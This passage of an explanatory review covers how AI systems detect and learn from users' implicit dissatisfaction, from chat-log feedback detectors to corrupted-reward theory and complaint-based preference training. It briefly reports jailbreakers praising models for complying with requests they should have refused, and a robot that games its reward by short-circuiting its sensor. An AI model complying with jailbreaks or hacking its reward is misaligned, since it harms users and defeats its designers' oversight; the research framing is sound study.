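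Liu and colleagues found far more feedback. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in the LMSYS conversations (they dropped one conversation because of a labelling error) and in 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages across both sets contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

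The difference does not seem to come from counting conversations in one case and messages in the other. A conversation counts as DSAT if even one of its messages does, so counting by conversation should produce the higher figure. The difference is larger when both are counted by message, since GPT-4 labelled only 4 percent of the messages in Shi and colleagues' data as DSAT.

Part of the explanation is the choice of conversations. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS sample from conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Their WildChat sample was random, but its conversations were fairly long, with about six user messages each. People who get a good first answer often have no reason to continue, so problems are probably more common in long conversations.

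The amount of dissatisfaction found also depends on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot was not quite what the user wanted. GPT-4 could choose "continuation" instead, so it may have classified many such requests as ordinary progress. When 109 of 111 late messages count as feedback, the label no longer distinguishes unhappy users from those who are building something step by step.

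Finally, GPT-4 missed just over half of the dissatisfied messages in the 50 conversations that people labelled by hand. These misses can't explain the whole gap. The published accuracy figures imply that people found dissatisfaction in about 30 percent of the messages in those conversations and that GPT-4 flagged about 17 percent, which is four times its rate for the full collection. The hand-labelled conversations must have contained more dissatisfaction than usual, and they were also unusually long, at roughly ten messages each.

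### How accurate is a language model as a detector?

Two numbers describe a detector's performance here. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and the hit rate, which these studies call recall, is the share of real cases it catches. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{hit rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{hit rate}}$$

A detector's F1 score is high only if both its precision (the share of flagged messages that are real cases) and its recall (the share of real cases it flags) are high. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, but its F1 score will be poor if real cases are rare.

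| Study and model | What it looks for | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Mixtral | Any of the five classes | 43% | 58% | 0.49 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Any of the five classes | 61% | 36% | 0.45 |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | Dissatisfaction | 83% | 48% | 0.61 |

These are all older models, and the tests differ too much to rank them. GPT-4o-mini's result is worse than it looks because most of the messages in its test contained feedback. By Liu and colleagues' counts, a program that flagged every message would have had a precision of about 83 percent and missed no feedback. The model did better on an easier test, with a hit rate of 69 percent on short excerpts that always ended in feedback.

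Don-Yehiya and colleagues used their detector to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M. If its precision was the same there, about 99,000 of them were not feedback by the researchers' own standard, though they considered many of the false alarms debatable. In their test, the detector never confused praise with complaints, which would have been the most harmful kind of error.

People disagree about these messages too. Two members of Liu's team reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, and 0.60 on which class it belonged to. Shi and colleagues' annotators reached 0.70 for satisfaction but only 0.54 for dissatisfaction, not much better than the 0.47 of the students who labelled annoyed telephone callers. GPT-4o agreed with the final human labels for dissatisfaction almost as well (0.50) as the annotators agreed with each other.

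However, the annotators had only the text, as did the detector. If a user hid their disappointment, both would miss it, and the detector would be scored as correct. A stricter test uses ratings from the users themselves. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such ratings for 6,474 answers that 90 people received while planning trips, meals, gifts or study. A score of 3 or less out of 5 counted as dissatisfaction. A language model given no examples detected dissatisfied turns with an F1 score of only 0.17, while a judge modelled on SPUR reached 0.30.

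Their own method reached 0.37 by first summarising how the same user had rated earlier answers, including what separated that person's 3s from their 4s. This helps because users apply the scale differently, and one person's 3 can mean the same as another's 5. Comparing speakers with themselves helps a voice detector for the same reason. These low scores are not directly comparable with the ones in the table, because the judges had to predict satisfaction from the answer, without the user's next message.

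### Timing and drift

Gooding and Grefenstette tried to detect dissatisfaction from the course of a conversation instead of its wording. They cite Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT use, in which software that judged satisfaction from text agreed only marginally with human ratings.

The TRACE method represents each message as an embedding, so that a conversation becomes a path through a space of meanings. It measures how much the assistant repeats itself, how abruptly the subject changes, how long the pauses are and how far the conversation strays from the user's goal. A model made of many decision trees turns these measurements into a satisfaction score. In the conversation about the television programme, TRACE could use the slow replies, the repeated apologies and the sudden change of subject, regardless of what the user said on leaving.

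The researchers had about 2,100 conversations that paid participants had rated on a five-point scale. They compared pairs with different ratings and checked how often each method gave the higher score to the conversation the user preferred, which guessing would do half the time.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| TRACE | 68.2% |
| Language model with the full transcript | 70.0% |
| Both combined | 80.2% |

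The first two methods disagreed on 39 percent of pairs, which is why combining them helped so much. TRACE did better on creative tasks and brainstorming, while the language model did better on tasks such as accessibility support, where users tended to say more directly whether they were satisfied.

Users were less satisfied when the assistant repeated itself and when conversations took more turns. Satisfaction was highest with pauses of moderate length, and lower with shorter or longer ones. The pattern also depended on the task, as drifting from the original goal was a sign of dissatisfaction when users were trying to fix a problem but not when they were exploring ideas.

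TRACE would be harder to use in an ordinary chatbot. Some of its measurements compare the conversation with a goal that participants wrote down for the researchers, and most users never state their goal so clearly. It also scores a conversation as a whole, so it can't show which answer caused the problem. Gooding and Grefenstette present it as a way to protect privacy because the final score depends on distances and times rather than words. However, software still has to process the words to calculate the distances.

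### Silent users and misleading praise

Detectors that depend on a user's reply get no signal from users who leave after one answer. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, only about a third of its million conversations remained. The users who left may have got what they needed or given up, and their conversations would look the same either way.

Users who stay often let mistakes pass as well. In a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier researchers marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that people comment more now because they expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally. Their classes still leave out users who notice an error and carry on, since nothing in those users' messages shows that they noticed. Shi and colleagues warn that dissatisfied users are more likely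 to comment than satisfied ones, so a dataset built from comments will overstate how dissatisfied users are.

Praise can mislead even when a detector classifies it correctly. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to measure the toxicity of 6,000 user messages. Requests whose answers received praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen requests. Looking at examples, the researchers found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and praised it to encourage further harmful answers.

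In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Those conversations came from a website for comparing models, where many people came to test the limits. In WildChat, where people mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average. This suggests that users were thanking the chatbot for good answers to difficult questions. Praise in WildChat may therefore deserve a reward that the same words in LMSYS-Chat-1M do not.

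## What if a reaction is misread, or nobody knows what it means?

The detectors described so far miss much of people's displeasure, and they also flag contented people as displeased. An agent can often still learn from them, as long as the errors are equally likely for all of its actions.

### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Suppose the lighting assistant can respond to an unclear request in two ways. Action A is to ask "which room?", which displeases 10 percent of users. Action B is to dim every light in the house, which displeases 20 percent. The detector has a hit rate of 36 percent, the same as GPT-4o-mini's for feedback in chat messages, and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the assistant takes each action 1,000 times, the detector produces these flags:

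| Action | Displeased users | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| B | 200 | 72 | 40 | 112 |

The detector flags A 8.1 percent of the time and B 11.2 percent. It misses nearly two thirds of the displeasure, and more than half of its flags for A are wrong, but A still ranks above B. The gap between their rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3.1.

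A short formula shows why. Let $p$ be the share of users an action displeases, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$P(\text{flag}) = ph + (1-p)f = f + p\,(h-f)$$

The first term is the same for both actions, so it cancels when we compare them:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid B) - P(\text{flag} \mid A) = (p_B - p_A)(h - f)$$

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the detector's hit rate and its false-alarm rate, here 0.36 − 0.05 = 0.31. The order stays the same as long as this difference is positive. If it is zero, the flags carry no information, and if it is negative, the agent would learn to displease people.

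A smaller gap takes more trials to detect. For the gap to reach twice its standard error, the assistant would have to try each action about 100 times if it could observe displeasure directly, and about 720 times with this detector.

False alarms can also distort the reward on longer tasks. If every flag subtracts one point, each extra step lowers the reward by 0.05 points on average even when the user is happy, so an agent that can end the conversation might learn to end it early.

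### When one kind of displeasure is quieter

Someone who dislikes the question "which room?" is already talking to the assistant and may groan aloud, while someone left in the dark may just get up and find the switch. Suppose the hit rate for B is therefore only 10 percent and everything else stays the same. In 1,000 uses of B, the detector flags 20 of the 200 displeased users and the same 40 contented ones, or 6 percent of all users. B then looks better than A, although it displeases twice as many people.

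The order reverses once the hit rate for B falls below about 20 percent. More data then makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer, and it learns to prefer actions that annoy people without their showing it clearly.

Real detectors' hit rates depend on the action. For example, Xu and colleagues' brain-signal decoder was slightly worse at catching wrong moves that went nowhere. A difference that small would rarely reverse a ranking, but the difference in hit rate between a groan and a walk to the switch could be much larger.

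### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows the error rates can undo the shrinking. Rearranging the first formula gives $p = (P(\text{flag}) - f)/(h - f)$, which turns A's 8.1 percent back into 10 percent and B's original 11.2 percent back into 20 percent.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, apply this kind of correction to each reward as it arrives, so that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the result. If displeasure is worth −1 and anything else 0, their formula becomes

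$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1-f}{h-f} & \text{after a flag} \\[2ex] \dfrac{f}{h-f} & \text{after no flag} \end{cases}$$

In the example, a flag counts as −3.06 and the absence of one as +0.16. A displeased user triggers a flag 36 percent of the time, so their average is 0.36 × (−3.06) + 0.64 × 0.16, or about −1, which is the correct value. A contented user's average is about 0, which is also correct.

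Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these corrected rewards still converges on the best policy. But the rewards vary more, because each flag now counts as three. Their upper bound on the data needed grows with $1/(h-f)^2$, which makes it about ten times as large here.

They tested the correction on five Atari games whose rewards they had corrupted on purpose. An agent that estimated the error rate and corrected for it scored higher on average than one that used the corrupted rewards as they were, by 85 percent when the error rate was 10 percent and by 81 percent when it was 30 percent. The benefit was uneven. In *Seaquest*, at the 30 percent rate, the correcting agent did worse, scoring 262 points against the other agent's 409.

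Estimating the error rates is harder with people than with games. Wang and colleagues' method collects many rewards for the same action in the same state, treats the most common one as the truth and counts the rest as errors. This works only if the true reward is always the same. B displeases some users and not others, so the method would conclude that B displeases nobody and count every flag as a false alarm. It would do the same for an action that annoyed everyone, because the detector would flag that action only 36 percent of the time.

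The correction also assumes that the error rates don't depend on the action. For B, the quieter action, it would convert a flag rate of 6 percent into an estimate that B displeases 3 percent of users, against 10 percent for A, which is more misleading than the raw figures. Using B's own hit rate of 10 percent would fix this, giving an estimate of (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 percent, but finding that hit rate requires asking users how they felt about B.

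When there are more than two levels of reward, errors can mislead an agent even if they don't depend on the action. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses a noise model that allows for this. For example, if mildly annoyed people grumbled but furious people fell silent, an action that infuriates people would look better than one that irritates them. The errors in this model still depend only on the true reward, so it does not describe people who are equally displeased by two actions but show it less after one of them.

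### Probabilities, abstention and calibration

A detector can also pass on a probability instead of a yes or no. A groan might count as 0.9 of a displeased reaction and a faint sigh as 0.4, a difference that a yes or no would lose. The probabilities have to be *calibrated*, meaning that 40 percent of the reactions rated 0.4 are displeased.

A detector that is calibrated on average can still misstate the true gap. Suppose the assistant in the first example uses A and B equally often, so that 15 percent of users are displeased overall, and the detector doesn't take into account which action came before a reaction. By Bayes' rule, the chance of displeasure is 56 percent after a flag and 11 percent without one. Averaging these probabilities over all reactions to each action gives 14.3 percent for A and 15.7 percent for B. The order is right, but the gap shrinks to 1.4 points because the detector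 pulls every estimate towards the overall average. With the quieter B, the order would still be wrong.

Another option is to abstain, ignoring any reaction too unclear to classify. This is safe if the unclear reactions are much the same for every action. But if the people who dislike B are the ones who react faintly, abstaining throws away most of the evidence against B. When a reaction is unclear, the assistant could instead ask the person about it, though this would interrupt them.

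Another source of error is that people show annoyance differently. Suppose Anna groans when she is annoyed and Ben says nothing. If the assistant mostly uses action A with Anna and action B with Ben, A will seem worse than B even if both are equally annoying. Calibrating the detector to each person would avoid this, but it needs labelled reactions from both.

*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review, reports that calibration for brain signals usually takes 20 to 30 minutes per user. Some of the experiments it covers skipped this step by using a decoder trained on other people, with acceptable results. Any calibration assumes that people will later react as they did in the session. If Ben groans at A and keeps quiet about B, calibration helps only if the session covered both.

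### What no correction can repair

Each remedy so far depends on some knowledge of how the detector goes wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that lack this knowledge. In their model, every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

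$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Their example is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

If there is no limit on how the reward signal might be corrupted, no agent can do well in every case. Everitt and colleagues measure *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start. They prove that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

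The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$, so 0.9 becomes 0.1. The corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false or whether the shower is good and the reward for baking cakes is false.

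The quieter B is a small example of the same problem. A flag rate of 6 percent fits a B that displeases 3 percent of users and has a hit rate of 36 percent, but it fits equally well a B that displeases 20 percent and has a hit rate of 10 percent. B is better than A in the first case and worse in the second, and we can't tell which is true, however many flags we collect.

Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues considered worlds in which only a few states give false rewards, good states are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even with only two corrupt states, an agent that pursued the observed reward could miss nearly all the true reward, and so could one that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true one.

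Learning about a state from other states does help. If at most $q$ states give false readings, and the agent can learn the reward of the shower from more than $2q$ different states, most of the readings must be right. A single source that the designers know to be reliable would also be enough. The lighting assistant might ask at breakfast whether last night's lights were all right, and compare the answer with the evening's flags.

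This works for faulty sensors, which distort readings only in certain places. It works less well for people with consistent habits, since someone too polite to complain in the evening may also be too polite to complain at breakfast. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling human misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

### Working out the task and the signals together

An agent can sometimes do without labelled reactions if it knows which tasks the person might have in mind. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues developed this idea in their 2014 paper on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*.

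In a simplified example, a device moves along a row of five squares, from the first to the last. A person wants it to stop at one of the squares, and each move produces one of two brain responses, X or Y. The device doesn't know which response means "right" and which means "wrong". The four moves produce X, X, X and Y.

| Target square | What the four moves would be | Can X and Y each have one meaning? |
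|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong | No |
| 2 | Right, wrong, wrong, wrong | No |
| 3 | Right, right, wrong, wrong | No |
| 4 | Right, right, right, wrong | Yes: X means right, Y means wrong |
| 5 | Right, right, right, right | No |

The responses make sense only if the fourth square is the target, so the device learns the target and the meaning of the signals at the same time. Real brain responses are noisy, so the software has to compare how well each target explains many responses rather than rule targets out after four moves.

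In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (2015), Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues tested the approach live with eight people and a device that moved over a grid. The approach gave usable control from the start, without the usual calibration session. But it requires a complete list of possible tasks, which is much harder to write for a living room than for a grid.

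A robot may also have the reverse problem of understanding its rewards but not its instructions. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) studies a robot that can detect a gesture, such as pointing left, but must learn from other feedback which action the gesture stands for.

### Interaction-grounded learning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, did away with the list of tasks. One of their examples is a smart speaker that learns its owner's particular ways of showing pleasure or annoyance. In each round there are four quantities:

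- the *context* $x$, such as the owner's request;
- the *action* $a$;
- a hidden *reward* $r$, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong;
- the *feedback vector* $y$, a list of numbers that describes the owner's reaction.

The agent observes everything except $r$. It has to learn a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$, which converts feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It can't simply look for the pair with the highest estimated reward, because a decoder that gives every reaction a 1 would always win. Xie and colleagues therefore look for the pair that does best compared with a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random:

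$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \psi) = V(\pi, \psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}}, \psi)$$

Here $V(\pi, \psi)$ is the average estimated reward when the agent follows $\pi$.

Suppose the owner hums when pleased and tuts when annoyed, and each time asks for one of four rooms. An assistant that picks rooms at random will be right a quarter of the time.

| Decoder | Policy | Estimated reward | Same for random actions | Difference |
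|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is good | Any | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Humming is good | Dim the requested room | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Tutting is good | Never dim the requested room | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The correct pair wins because random behaviour is enough to annoy the owner, but pleasing them takes skill. With only two rooms, random choices would be right half the time, so both pairs would score 0.5 and the assistant couldn't tell whether humming or tutting meant approval.

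Grouping similar reactions together would separate the hums from the tuts, but it would not show which of them meant approval. Xie and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can succeed in general, because different meanings can produce the same collection of reactions.

Their own guarantee depends on *conditional independence*: once the reward is fixed, the feedback must not depend on the context or the action. An annoyed owner has to tut in the same way whatever they asked for and whatever the assistant did. The objective then simplifies to

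$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=0]\big)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the true average reward. For a decoder that answers yes or no, the second factor is its hit rate for pleased reactions minus its false-alarm rate. A poor decoder shrinks the differences between policies without reordering them, just as the detector did with A and B. Displeasure that is quieter after B would break the assumption here as well.

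Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The agent named the digit in a picture and received another picture as feedback, a handwritten 1 if the answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples the agent was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for one that received the true reward.

That feedback was much easier to interpret than a sigh. A version that learned as it went also began with 4,000 random answers, so an owner who gave ten commands a day would get random lighting for more than a year.

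### Feedback that depends on the action

A microphone in the living room picks up sounds the assistant causes as well as those its owner makes. If the kitchen dimmer buzzes, a decoder that treats buzzing as good, paired with a policy of always dimming the kitchen, would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the same as the correct decoder and policy.

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, avoid this by learning a separate decoder for each action. Every recording of the kitchen dimming contains the buzz, so the buzz no longer distinguishes one from another. For each action, the method trains two functions. The predictor $f$ estimates the reward from the request, and the decoder $\psi$ estimates it from the reaction. Training makes

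$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[(f(x) - \psi(y))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[(f(x) - \psi(y))^2\big]$$

as small as possible. In other words, the two estimates should agree when a request and a reaction belong together, and disagree when the software pairs them at random. The method assumes that, for a given action, a request can affect the reaction only through the reward. Whatever the request and the reaction have in common must then be whether the owner wanted the kitchen dimmed.

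The decoder may still get good and bad backwards and rate tutting as good. The agent checks for this one action at a time. If the agent has information that dimming the kitchen is usually wrong, but the decoder rates most reactions to it as good, the agent swaps the decoder's good and bad ratings.

This relaxes the condition that the quieter B violated, because displeasure can now look different after each action. However, the theory assumes that some decoder can tell right from wrong perfectly for every action, so it doesn't help when displeasure leaves no trace in 90 percent of cases. No method can succeed without assumptions, because if the feedback merely repeated the request and the action, it would fit every possible reward.

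The researchers turned public classification datasets into tests. The feedback consisted of the agent's answer and whether it was correct, but the agent was not told which number was which. They also simulated brain scans of someone thinking of a 7, 8 or 9 while the agent guessed the number. The signal mixed the person's perception of the guess with their judgement of whether it matched.

| Test | 2021 method | 2022 method | Agent given the true reward |
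|---|---|---|---|
| 271 datasets | 16% | 36% | 58% |
| 83 of these with at least 70,000 examples | 12% | 50% | 58% |
| Brain scans, 1% noise | 33% | 89% | Not reported |
| Brain scans, 10% noise | 33% | 64% | Not reported |

On the datasets, the 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer, which scored 23 to 25 percent. On the brain scans, it did no better than guessing. The 2022 method did much better, but it needed a lot of data, and 10 percent noise reduced its accuracy on the scans by a quarter.

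### When people are indifferent

Both methods treat every outcome as right or wrong. On a website, people ignore most of what they see, and getting them to press "dislike" can be as hard as pleasing them. An agent that looks for rare reactions may therefore pursue dislikes. In a simulation in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022), an agent that assumed only two kinds of outcome swung back and forth between satisfying users and dissatisfying them.

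In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) add a third state, with rewards of 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. They let different users show these states in different ways, but assume that each user shows them the same way for all content.

The agent first separates indifference from liking and disliking by using the user's reaction to guess which post they saw. Suppose it shows one of four posts at random, so each has a 25 percent chance. An indifferent user reacts the same way to every dull post, so the agent learns only that the post was a dull one. If users are indifferent more than half the time, this can at most double a post's probability, to 50 percent. A reaction that raises one post's probability above 50 percent must therefore come from someone who liked or disliked it.

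To tell liking from disliking, the agent needs one signal that satisfied users never give, such as pressing "dislike". Only some dissatisfied users have to give it. If a fifth of them do, the agent counts each dislike as −5 and every other strong reaction, such as a skip, as +1. Among five dissatisfied users, one dislike and four skips still add up to −1. In the simulation, dissatisfied users skipped 80 percent of the time, and the agent still learned their preferences.

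Maghakian and colleagues also simulated the readers of five news organisations on Facebook, using the "angry" reaction as the definite sign of dissatisfaction. Their method was the only one of three that consistently chose posts readers enjoyed. Rewarding comments, which Facebook had once promoted as a sign of meaningful interaction, increased dissatisfaction in three of the five groups. But the researchers estimated who was satisfied partly from the same reaction counts, so the evidence is weaker than if they had asked readers directly.

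The strongest test used millions of interactions from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The two-state method increased dislikes by about a third compared with a reward function that engineers had designed by hand. The three-state method showed no clear difference from the engineers' reward in clicks, likes or dislikes. Maghakian and colleagues describe it as better in their discussion, but their figures support only a tie. A tie is still useful because the agent had no access to the engineers' reward function.

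Xie and colleagues' 2022 method lets feedback depend on the action, and Maghakian and colleagues' method lets it depend on the person, but neither lets it depend on both without restriction. Maghakian and colleagues consider the unrestricted problem intractable. If an assistant's owner groans at its questions but silently puts up with the dark, the case would satisfy the assumptions of Xie and colleagues' method only if that silence differed detectably from the owner's reaction when content.

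Later research has mostly strengthened the theory for feedback that varies between people. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) also infers the action from the reaction. It uses a cautious reward estimate that is close to the true reward for the best policy and too low for the others, so the agent has no reason to prefer a bad policy. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) studies tasks with several steps. Its motivating example is a chatbot whose users judge a whole conversation by the final answer.

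## How are language models trained on users' complaints?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe for two, gets one for six and replies, "No, I wanted it for two." The simplest way to train on that reply is to treat it only as evidence that the answer was bad, and penalise that answer. A developer can also pair the bad answer with a better one and train the model to prefer the latter. Or the developer can use the content of the reply, which here shows that the number of servings was wrong.

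### Using only the sign

In 2018, Shi and Yu included users' sentiment in the reward for a system that gave bus information. The following year, Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its user was. It saved exchanges as new training data when they seemed to be going well, and asked for explicit feedback when the user seemed dissatisfied.

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, did not ask the extra question. They had a model play a game with online workers in which both players see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person describes three to five of the shapes, and the model, which can only select and deselect shapes, has 20 turns to select exactly those. People tend to comment as they go ("good", "deselect the last one") because that is how they finish the game.

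After each round of games, the researchers did three things:

1. They gave a language model the conversation around each past move and asked whether the person's next remark was positive or negative feedback. Some versions also allowed "neutral".
2. They retrained the player on the labelled moves from all rounds so far.
3. They sent the retrained player back to play with people, which produced the data for the next round.

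The labeller was the same model as the player, but without any training on the game. It didn't need to be good at the game, because recognising "no, not that one" as a complaint is much easier than working out which shape looks like a bat.

The researchers compared several ways of doing the second step. One gives each move a reward of 1 for positive feedback, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. A penalty lowers the logarithm of a move's probability. Because that logarithm has no lower limit, training could keep making an already unlikely move less likely indefinitely. To prevent this, the researchers multiply each penalty by the move's current probability divided by its probability when the model made it. If the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the penalty shrinks from −0.1 to −0.01.

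Another way, filtered fine-tuning, throws out the moves that drew complaints and trains the model to imitate the ones that drew positive feedback. This worked best. Over six rounds, the success rate rose from 31 to 82 percent, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. To check whether the workers had simply learned to give clearer descriptions, the researchers brought the initial model back for the last round. It won only 33 percent of its games, so the workers' practice probably doesn't explain the improvement.

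The best method for learning from reactions used complaints only to decide which examples to leave out. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible moves. There are 582 ways to choose three to five shapes from ten. If the model had to guess the whole set at once, a "yes" would identify it, but a "no" would rule out only one of the 582 possibilities. In their experiment, adding the negative examples seemed to hinder the model's learning.

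Filtering also suited the kinds of mistakes the labeller made. When people checked its labels, more than 90 percent of the moves it had marked as positive had drawn positive or neutral reactions. It missed many other good moves, but that only reduces the training data, whereas the model learns to imitate any bad move marked as good.

This is unusually direct evidence, because real people reacted to the model's own moves and then played against the retrained version. But the game is narrow, and the researchers think the training probably weakened the model's other abilities. Pairs of human players also won every game. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses a similar loop with its customers.

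### Pairing the bad answer with a better one

A penalty makes the recipe for six less likely without making any particular alternative more likely. A preference pair provides the alternative. The usual way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with two copies of a model. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed as a reference, and training changes the other, $\pi_\theta$. For a request $x$, a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, the loss is

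$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was at the start. The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change counts.

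Before training, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training, the better answer is about seven times as likely as before, so its logarithm is +2, and the worse one is about a twentieth as likely, so its logarithm is −3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the number inside the brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474.

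The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, although both answers would then be less likely than before. The loss can therefore fall even if the model becomes less likely to give the better answer.

A conversation that contains a complaint provides the worse answer, but usually not the better one. Wang and colleagues designed DRIFT to fill this gap with the model's own answers. They used WildFeedback, the labelled conversations between real people and ChatGPT:

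1. Warm up the model with DPO on 491 cases in which a user complained about one answer and was satisfied with the revised version.
2. Take the answers that drew complaints, about 11,000 in all, as the rejected halves of new pairs.
3. Have the current model write a fresh answer to each request, and use it as the chosen half.
4. Train on all the pairs once with DPO, then return to step 3 with the updated model.

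In step 3, the prompt includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve on the earlier answer, so the model would read "No, I wanted it for two" before writing the new recipe.

DRIFT never checks that the new answer is better than the old one. It often probably is, because the old answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the models being trained were newer ones from the Qwen2.5 family. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0. Before this training, the smaller Qwen model scores 48.7 and the larger one 55.1. A version of GPT-4 scores 52.3, so it is less clear that the smaller Qwen model improves on GPT-4's answers.

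The researchers compared DRIFT with two other methods that build preference pairs repeatedly. SPIN uses an answer that satisfied a user as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers, but it is shown the user's complaint only when writing the chosen one.

WildBench and the other test, AlpacaEval 2.0, use language models rather than users as judges to score or compare answers. AlpacaEval reports how often the judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. Because judges tend to favour long answers, it also reports this win rate corrected for length. The table shows the scores after two rounds with about 4,000 examples. The two Qwen models have about 7 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

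| Training | WildBench, 7B / 14B | AlpacaEval win rate, 7B / 14B | Corrected for length, 7B / 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 / 55.1 | 37.7% / 36.7% | 39.7% / 43.6% |
| SPIN | 37.9 / 44.0 | 20.6% / 18.6% | 29.0% / 30.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 / 56.6 | 41.2% / 48.3% | 40.1% / 47.3% |
| DRIFT | 51.1 / 57.6 | 43.8% / 46.8% | 41.5% / 43.5% |

DRIFT has the highest WildBench scores at both model sizes. Wang and colleagues state that it beats the other methods on every measure, but iterative DPO has higher AlpacaEval scores for the larger model. DRIFT raised that model's AlpacaEval win rate by ten points but didn't raise its length-corrected win rate. The model's answers on WildBench also became about 45 percent longer, so the extra length may explain much of the AlpacaEval gain.

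Training on all 11,000 examples improved DRIFT's results, raising the smaller model to 51.7 on WildBench and a 46.6 percent win rate, but made iterative DPO's results worse. In a longer run with the smaller model, DRIFT kept improving until the fourth round, while the other two methods peaked after the first.

The researchers explain SPIN's decline mathematically. DPO trains a model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. SPIN uses the model's own answers as the rejected ones, so as the model learns to imitate the chosen answers, the two become similar and the two effects cancel out. DRIFT avoids this by keeping an old answer from another model as the rejected answer. Their proof that DRIFT improves the model assumes that the chosen answers are better often enough, which DRIFT doesn't check.

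Another, simpler explanation is that SPIN trains the newer model to imitate an older model's answers, while DRIFT trains it to avoid them. This difference could give DRIFT an advantage over SPIN even if the users' complaints contained no useful information.

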